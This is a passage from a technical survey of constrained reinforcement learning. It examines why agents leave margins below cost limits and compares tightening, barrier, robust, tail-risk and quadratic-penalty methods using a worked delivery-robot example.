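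Tuning is even harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) tested 30 combinations of PID gains, with five runs each, on a ball that had to circle inside a boundary while keeping its speed between a minimum and a maximum. The costs stayed fairly steady near their limits only in a narrow range of gains, around an integral gain of 0.001.

Lim and Yoo also tested constraints that were redundant by design. They trained a two-legged robot to reach goals under six constraints, such as keeping its body within 15 degrees of upright, and added two looser copies of each, for example at 20 and 25 degrees. A robot that tilts past 20 degrees has also tilted past 15, so the looser copies can't record more cost than the original.

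At every step, the LOCU method ignores any constraint whose margin is too large for one policy update to use up. In the first fifth of training, 9.5 of the 18 constraints affected a typical update, and by the end only 4.9 did. The robot met all its limits and kept the reward it had earned with six constraints. Constraints with plenty of margin thus had no influence on the policy. However, LOCU has no multiplier that carries over between updates, so this test can't show whether an ordinary multiplier would have kept penalising them for a while.

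### Possible explanations for the margin

Lag in the multiplier explains some of the PID results, but it leaves cost above the limit, not below it. On the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID agent's cost was still 17.5 over the limit at the end of training. With an integral gain of 0.0001, an excess of that size raises the multiplier by less than 0.002 per update, or about 3 over an entire run of 1,750 updates. The multiplier was probably still rising when training stopped.

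The floor at zero may explain why final costs under the standard update averaged 86 per cent of the limit when the limit was 400. Spoor and colleagues use a step size of 0.035, so a cost 10 per cent below a limit of 400 lowers the multiplier by 1.4 in one update, while a cost 10 per cent below a limit of 25 lowers it by 0.09. If the useful values of the multiplier are near 1, as the gradient scaling suggests, a single update can take it to zero at the higher limit, and the average cost can then stay below the limit. Spoor and colleagues plot the multiplier only as an average over runs, so readers can't tell from the plot how often individual runs reached zero.

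Under the limit of 10, poor optimisation seems a more likely explanation than the floor. Steps are small there, but costs still averaged 88 per cent of the limit. The button agents had the largest percentage margin and a return of only 0.5, compared with 5.6 under the limit of 25.

Noise in the measured cost could leave a margin by pushing the multiplier to zero more often, but the one direct test is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues added noise of increasing strength while training their method on Swimmer:

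| Noise level | Final cost | Episodes over the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4 | 12% | 39.6 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 28% | 19.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5% | 17.2 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 29% | 20.5 |

Only the middle noise level lowered the cost much, and every level roughly halved the return. At levels 2 and 10, the average margin hardly changed, but more than twice as many episodes exceeded the limit.

A biased cost critic is the least likely cause of a lasting margin in PPO-Lagrangian. The algorithm uses the critic to update the policy, but it updates the multiplier from the costs of actual episodes. If the critic's bias pushed the measured cost below the limit, the multiplier would fall until the cost returned to the limit or the multiplier reached zero.

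### An experiment to separate them

A useful experiment would include a limit that is clearly slack. On the goal task, where unconstrained agents have a cost of around 50, researchers could train agents with limits of 25 and 100, and others with no limit. They could then compare the agents trained under the limit of 100 with the unconstrained agents. If both had a cost of around 50, the constrained agents would have a large margin without being any more cautious. A cost of 35 under the limit of 100 would suggest that the multiplier had changed the policy.

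They could then copy each trained agent and continue training the copies with one change at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the multiplier to zero, then resume updates | Lag | The margin shrinks and doesn't return |
| Reduce the multiplier's step size tenfold | Swings that reach zero | The average margin shrinks |
| Measure ten times as many episodes per update | Noise | The margin shrinks |
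| Hold the multiplier fixed and train the policy for longer | Poor optimisation | The return rises at that multiplier |
| Stop training and measure several thousand new episodes | Biased cost estimate | The new cost differs from the estimate |

Resetting the multiplier to zero under the slack limit would also show whether the agent's caution is learned or comes from a leftover penalty. If its cost stays at 35 while the multiplier is held at zero, the agent has learned a safer policy that no longer depends on the penalty. The researchers could then test how easily it abandons that policy by adding a second route with the same reward and more hazards.

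With a cost limit of 25, an 8 per cent margin is a difference of 2, while the standard deviation across runs in Spoor and colleagues' tests was typically about 5. The experiment would need about 50 runs per setting, five times as many as they used, to detect such a margin four times out of five.

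## Ways to make margin worth something to the agent

The margins in these experiments varied too much between runs to rely on. A designer who wants a dependable margin has to change the problem that the agent solves. Some changes tighten the limit, so the agent keeps its expected cost lower but still gains nothing by reducing it further. Others penalize expected cost even when it is below the limit. The quieter variant of route A tests the difference, because under a limit of 0.40 only a robot penalized for cost below the limit has a reason to prefer it.

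### Tightening the limit

Constraint tightening trains the agent against a limit of *d* − κ instead of *d*, for some reserve κ > 0. Under a limit of 0.20, a reserve of 0.05 keeps the delivery robot's expected collisions at 0.15 and lowers its reward from 9 to 8.5. Under a limit of 0.40, the same reserve changes nothing, because route A still complies with the tightened limit of 0.35.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses a reserve to absorb training errors. Without one, its algorithm comes within some error ε of the best reward but may exceed the limit by ε. A suitable reserve brings the expected violation to zero and still keeps the reward within ε of the best.

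They also bound the reward lost by keeping the reserve. Suppose some policy meets the limit with a margin φ. An agent that follows this policy with probability κ/φ, and the original optimum otherwise, has a margin of at least κ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most κ/φ. For the robot, the bound is κ/φ times the difference in reward between the two policies. Under the limit of 0.20, route B has a margin of 0.10 and earns 1 less than the optimum, so keeping a reserve of 0.05 reduces the reward by at most 0.5. The actual reduction is also 0.5.

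This reserve shrinks by design, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training samples, so four times the data halves it and a well-trained agent ends up almost at the limit. The guarantee holds only on average over training runs, so a single run can still exceed the limit. In a test on a simulated queue with room for five customers, averaged over 200 runs, the reserve kept both constraints satisfied with some room to spare, and the reward was about the same as without it. The designer has to choose κ, and the algorithm needs a value for φ.

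In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs via Decaying Safety Margins*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) present FlexDOME, an algorithm that starts with a large reserve while the agent knows little about its environment and shrinks it as the estimates improve. Like Müller and colleagues, they count only violations. In each episode, the violation is at most the learning error minus the reserve, or zero if the reserve is larger. The lost reward is at most the learning error plus a multiple of the reserve. If the reserve shrinks no faster than the error, the total violation stays almost constant however long training lasts.

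As a result, the agent approaches the best reward slowly. After *t* episodes the reserve is roughly proportional to $t^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Ignoring constants, the total reward lost over a million episodes is on the order of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for the best methods whose guarantees cover only an average of their policies.

The reserve in the theorem is also far too large to use. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001. FlexDOME then had almost no violations, and under a fixed limit it earned slightly less reward than a rival method. These results are encouraging for the algorithm, but they provide little evidence about the reserve that the proof requires.

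### A logarithmic barrier

A barrier method drops the multiplier and adds the logarithm of the margin to the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)+\mu\log\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big),$$

where μ > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla J_R-\frac{\mu}{d-J_C}\,\nabla J_C,$$

which is an ordinary step on the Lagrangian with an implied multiplier of μ/margin. The multiplier times the margin is therefore always μ, where complementary slackness would make it zero. The price is positive at every margin, and it grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit. With μ = 0.5, it is 5 at a margin of 0.10 and 50 at a margin of 0.01.

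Between routes B and A, the robot gains 10 units of reward per expected collision, so it settles where μ/margin equals 10, unless it reaches one of the two routes first:

| Limit | μ | Expected collisions | Margin | Reward | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 9.5 | 10 |

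Under the limit of 0.20, a barrier with μ = 0.5 has the same effect as a reserve of 0.05. Under the limit of 0.40, it leaves the robot on route A, because a marginal penalty of 5 on collisions is too low to make route B worthwhile. The penalty is still positive, so the robot would switch to the quieter variant of route A if it found it. A stronger barrier, with μ = 1.5, raises the marginal penalty at route A to 15, and the robot lowers its expected collisions to 0.25.

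The barrier never costs more than μ in reward. Its best policy also maximises the Lagrangian at the implied multiplier, because the barrier objective is concave in the occupancy measure. Hence

$$F(d)\;\le\; g(\lambda)\;=\;J_R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\;=\;J_R(\pi)+\mu.$$

In the first row of the table, the robot loses exactly 0.5. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a similar bound for parameterised policies, with one μ for each constraint and extra terms to account for a limited policy class and unfinished training.

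The barrier is used mainly to keep the agent within its limits throughout training. The algorithm starts from a policy known to be safe and, with high probability, keeps every later policy at least a constant times μ away from the limit. The constant shrinks exponentially as the number of constraints grows. The proof also assumes that whenever a policy is near a limit, some change to its parameters would move it away at a minimum rate. Without this assumption, the margin could become exponentially small.

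Staying safe during training takes a lot of data. When the margin is small, a small error in measuring it greatly changes the weight on the constraint. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin requires 16 times as many episodes per update. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples in total to come within ε of the best reward, compared with 1/ε⁴ for a method that controls only the average violation. In a small grid test, the algorithm stayed safe by adjusting its own step size, while two other methods needed manual tuning.

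### Barriers and human feedback

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the barrier where nobody can measure the cost directly. Their agent learns from people who judge which of two responses is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single response meets the safety requirement. The algorithm must infer the margin from these binary judgments.

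The effective multiplier is μ divided by the margin, so errors in estimating the margin matter most near the limit. With μ = 0.5 and a true margin of 0.05, the multiplier should be 10. An estimate that is 0.01 too low raises it to 12.5, and one that is 0.01 too high lowers it to 8.3. At a true margin of 0.02, the same errors give multipliers of 50 and 16.7 instead of 25. Chen and colleagues divide by the lower end of the margin's confidence interval, so that any error makes the multiplier too high and pushes the policy further from the limit. They also limit each step to using at most half of any margin.

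With high probability, every policy in training stays at least a fixed multiple of μ away from every limit, and the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries stay at least half that far away. Halving the permitted reward error takes about 256 times as many human judgments, going by the leading term of the bound.

They compared the method with a primal-dual algorithm on a small artificial problem and on a language model with three billion parameters:

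| Test | Policies over a limit, primal-dual | Smallest margin, primal-dual | Smallest margin, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem, little noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | +0.052 |
| Artificial problem, more noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | +0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | +0.025 |

The barrier figures for the artificial problem include the altered policies. The barrier method had no violations in any test, though it earned less reward. On the language model, it raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. Some of that difference came from primal-dual policies that broke the limit; those that met it averaged 2.86.

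The evidence for safe training is fairly strong on these tasks, but the language-model test was modest. It trained only eight parameters and used other models to simulate the human judges. Agents trained for reward alone broke the limits in both settings, so the limits bind. The tests therefore show the effect of the barrier's steep penalty near a limit, but not of its weaker penalty on a constraint the agent would meet anyway.

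### Penalties that disappear inside the limit

In an augmented Lagrangian, the effective multiplier on the constraint also depends on the margin, but it falls to zero at a finite distance from the limit, as in the method of Lu and colleagues. In the standard version, this effective multiplier becomes the next value of λ. Suppose the robot has a limit of 0.40, a leftover multiplier of 12 and a quadratic term of strength 100. On route A, the margin of 0.10 reduces the effective multiplier by 10, to 2, and the next update reduces it to zero. The method therefore quickly removes the leftover pressure to stay below the limit, which a designer who wants margin would need to keep.

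*CSPO* adds a penalty only when the policy exceeds the limit. It calculates the shortest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit, using the cost gradient $g_c$, and turns this into an extra price. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_C-d)}{\|g_c\|^2},$$

where α is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove.

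The gradient of cost with respect to the robot's probability of taking route A rather than B is 0.20. Under the limit of 0.20, route A violates the constraint by 0.10, so with α = 1 the extra penalty weight is 0.10/0.20² = 2.5. The extra weight is zero on route B, and on both routes under the limit of 0.40. *CSPO* proves that its modified problem has the same KKT solutions as the original, so a slack constraint again has a multiplier of zero. Neither method reduces reward at the optimum, and each adds a strength parameter, but neither gives the robot an incentive to keep a margin.

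### A multiplier for every state

*Feasible Actor-Critic* applies the safety limit to every possible starting state, rather than to the average across them, and trains a neural network to output a separate multiplier for each. In its emergency braking example, a car that is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is closer than that, no policy can prevent a collision, and the multiplier for that state grows without bound. The multiplier is positive and finite in states where the limit just holds, and zero in states where the car has margin.

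Separate limits can still leave margin in the overall average. Suppose the street is quiet on half of the days and busy on the others. Route A has 0.15 expected collisions on quiet days and 0.45 on busy ones, and route B always has 0.10. Under an average limit of 0.30, the robot can take A every day and earn 10. If the limit of 0.30 applies separately to each kind of day, the robot has to take B on three busy-day trips in seven:

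| Day | Expected collisions | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.15 | 10 | 0 |
| Busy | 0.30 | 9.14 | 5.7 |
| Average | 0.225 | 9.57 | |

The average now has a margin of 0.075, and reward is 0.43 lower. On quiet days, however, the robot gains nothing by reducing its collisions further.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* states a theorem that the best policy under a separate safety limit for each starting state earns at least as much reward as the best policy under one limit on the average across starting states. This is hard to reconcile with another of its theorems, which shows that every policy meeting the separate limits also meets the average one, provided every starting state can be safe. The policies that meet the separate limits are then a subset of those that meet the average limit, so the best of them can earn at most the same reward.

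A multiplier network can also unintentionally give the agent a reason to keep a margin. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* reports that such networks can generalise from hazards to nearby safe states and penalise those too, which it treats as a fault. Its method trains the network to match the augmented Lagrangian update for each state, and its convergence proof requires the final multiplier to be zero wherever the constraint holds with margin.

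In practice, the same paper sets a limit of zero on each state's expected future violations. These can't be negative, so even a perfectly safe state has no margin, and the target for its multiplier is the multiplier's current value. A mistaken multiplier on a safe state could therefore last, as with the robot that stays in the depot under a limit of zero, but the designer could hardly plan for it. The method also adds several design choices, including the network, the penalty's strength and how quickly that strength grows.

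### Limits for the worst environment

A robust constraint must hold in every environment in an uncertainty set, a range of models the designer considers possible. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives the example of a robot whose ageing equipment moves differently from the simulated version. If the limit binds in the worst environment, the agent normally has some margin in the expected one.

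For example, if the robot's true collision rates could be 25% higher than its estimates, it has to keep its estimated rate at or below 0.16 to meet a limit of 0.20. That leaves a margin of at least 0.04 if the estimates are right. Under the limit of 0.40, the worst case for route A is 0.375, so the constraint is still slack and the robot behaves as before.

A robust constraint amounts to tightening the limit when every estimate is equally uncertain, but not when the robot knows some routes better than others. Suppose the rates for A and C are certain, but B's could be as high as 0.20. Under the limit of 0.20, the robot avoids B. It takes A on about two trips in three and C on the rest, for a reward of 8.28 and no margin. A robust constraint protects against the uncertainty that the designer describes, but an agent can satisfy it by choosing routes whose risks are well known rather than routes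 whose risks are low.

The designer has to choose the uncertainty set, and training becomes harder. Bossens and Nitanda train an adversarial model of the environment alongside the policy, so that the policy always faces a near-worst-case model. Multipliers are also less reliable, because the occupancy measures under worst-case models may not form a convex set (*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, 2025). *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* therefore drops the multiplier and adapts CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost.

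*TCRL* (2026) applies the same idea to an attacker who distorts the agent's observations. The worst-case cost has to meet the limit for any distortion within an "attack budget", another number the designer has to choose.

### Limits on the worst episodes

A tail constraint limits the worst outcomes that chance produces in a known environment. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the standard form, which limits conditional value at risk. The designer chooses what share of episodes counts as the worst.

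Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries a day, with at most one collision on each, and collisions are independent across deliveries. Requiring the worst tenth of days to average no more than 20 collisions holds the overall average to about 14. This leaves a margin of about 6 collisions a day against an average limit of 20, but reduces the reward per delivery from 9 to about 8.4. If the tail limit is 40 instead, route A still meets it, because its worst tenth of days average about 38 collisions. The multiplier is then zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer the quieter variant.

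Some methods leave more margin than the tail requirement needs, because they use a cautious approximation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. It replaces this probability with an upper bound, Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the cost. For a probability of one tenth, the bound requires

$$\text{mean}+3\times\text{standard deviation}\;\le\; d.$$

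If the robot may exceed 20 collisions on at most one day in ten, the inequality restricts it to an average of about 11, although an average of about 15 would meet the requirement. The stricter limit reduces its reward by roughly 0.5 per delivery.

How often a tail limit matters depends on the task. *BCPPO*, a method designed to lower tail costs, reports results for 175 final policies from its own and competing algorithms. In 18 of them, the average cost was within the budget but the average cost of the worst episodes exceeded it. In 30 per-task comparisons with competitors, *BCPPO* had both more reward and a lower tail cost in 13, and did better on one measure but worse on the other in the remaining 17. On two running tasks, competing methods often earned more reward but had higher tail costs.

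Tail constraints also take more work to set up. The designer has to choose the share of bad episodes as well as the limit. *BCPPO* trains five networks to predict costs, although the finished agent doesn't need them. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) learns a second variable alongside the multiplier, with its own step size.

### A penalty with no threshold

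The most direct way to reward margin is to make expected cost part of the objective at every level. Let the agent maximise

$$J_R(\pi)-\tfrac{k}{2}\,J_C(\pi)^2,$$

where *k* > 0. This utility is concave in cost, so each additional collision costs more than the one before. Its gradient is $\nabla J_R-kJ_C\nabla J_C$, so the price on cost is $kJ_C$. The price is positive whenever expected cost is positive, and it doesn't depend on any limit.

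With *k* = 40, the marginal penalty per expected collision is 12 on route A and 4 on route B. The robot settles between them at 0.25 expected collisions, where the marginal penalty is 10, and earns 9.5. A fixed penalty per collision would make it switch abruptly from A to B as the penalty passed 10. With the quadratic penalty, raising *k* from 33 to 100 gradually lowers its expected collisions from 0.30 to 0.10. The marginal penalty also shrinks as collisions become rare, so the robot has little reason to stay in the depot.

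The designer can also keep a strict limit alongside the quadratic penalty. A limit of 0.20 binds because the robot would otherwise choose 0.25. At 0.20, the marginal penalty is 8 and the multiplier adds 2, for a total of 10. Under a limit of 0.40, the multiplier is zero, as complementary slackness requires, but the robot stays at 0.25 because the penalty is now part of its objective.

An objective like this is no longer linear in the occupancy measure, but related methods exist. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a broad class of functions of the occupancy measure, with constrained reinforcement learning as a linear special case when Slater's condition holds. Bai and colleagues mention an extension of their method to concave utilities. Neither paper tests such a utility as a way to keep margin, so the case for it is mathematical.

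Choosing *k*, or more generally the whole curve, is difficult. Ray and colleagues preferred limits partly because designers can't easily say how much reward a collision is worth, and this method requires them to say it. A wrong answer reduces reward even when the limit is generous. With *k* = 100, the robot would take route B under a limit of 0.40 and lose 2 units of reward, perhaps for safety that nobody wanted.

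### When a new route opens

Route D, with a reward of 11 and 0.50 expected collisions, is a harder test than the original three routes. Each cell below gives expected collisions and then reward per delivery:

| Method | Limit 0.20 | Limit 0.40 | Limit 0.40, with route D | Prefers the quieter route A at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain limit, augmented Lagrangian or CSPO | 0.20 / 9 | 0.30 / 10 | 0.40 / 10.5 | No |
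| Reserve of 0.05 | 0.15 / 8.5 | 0.30 / 10 | 0.35 / 10.25 | No |
| Rates up to a quarter higher | 0.16 / 8.6 | 0.30 / 10 | 0.32 / 10.1 | No |
| Limit on the worst tenth of days | 0.14 / 8.4 | 0.30 / 10 | 0.32 / 10.1 | No |
| Barrier, μ = 0.5 | 0.15 / 8.5 | 0.30 / 10 | 0.30 / 10 | Yes |
| Quadratic penalty, *k* = 40, plus the limit | 0.20 / 9 | 0.25 / 9.5 | 0.25 / 9.5 | Yes |

Under methods that move the limit, the robot keeps only the margin the designer asked for and gives up the rest as soon as D opens. With the barrier, the robot stays on A, because D offers 5 units of reward per additional collision and the barrier's penalty on A is also 5 units per additional collision.

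Under the barrier, the robot would still give up margin if D earned more. If D earned 12 instead of 11, it would yield 10 per additional collision, and the robot would halve its margin to 0.05. Under the quadratic penalty, the robot would keep a margin of 0.25 until D earned more than 12. Above that, it would mix B and D and move towards the limit, which it would reach once D earned 14.4. The barrier always leaves some margin, but its penalty per additional collision shrinks as the limit becomes more generous. On route A, raising the limit from 0.40 to 1.30 would reduce that penalty from 5 to 0.5, while the quadratic penalty would still add 12 per additional collision.
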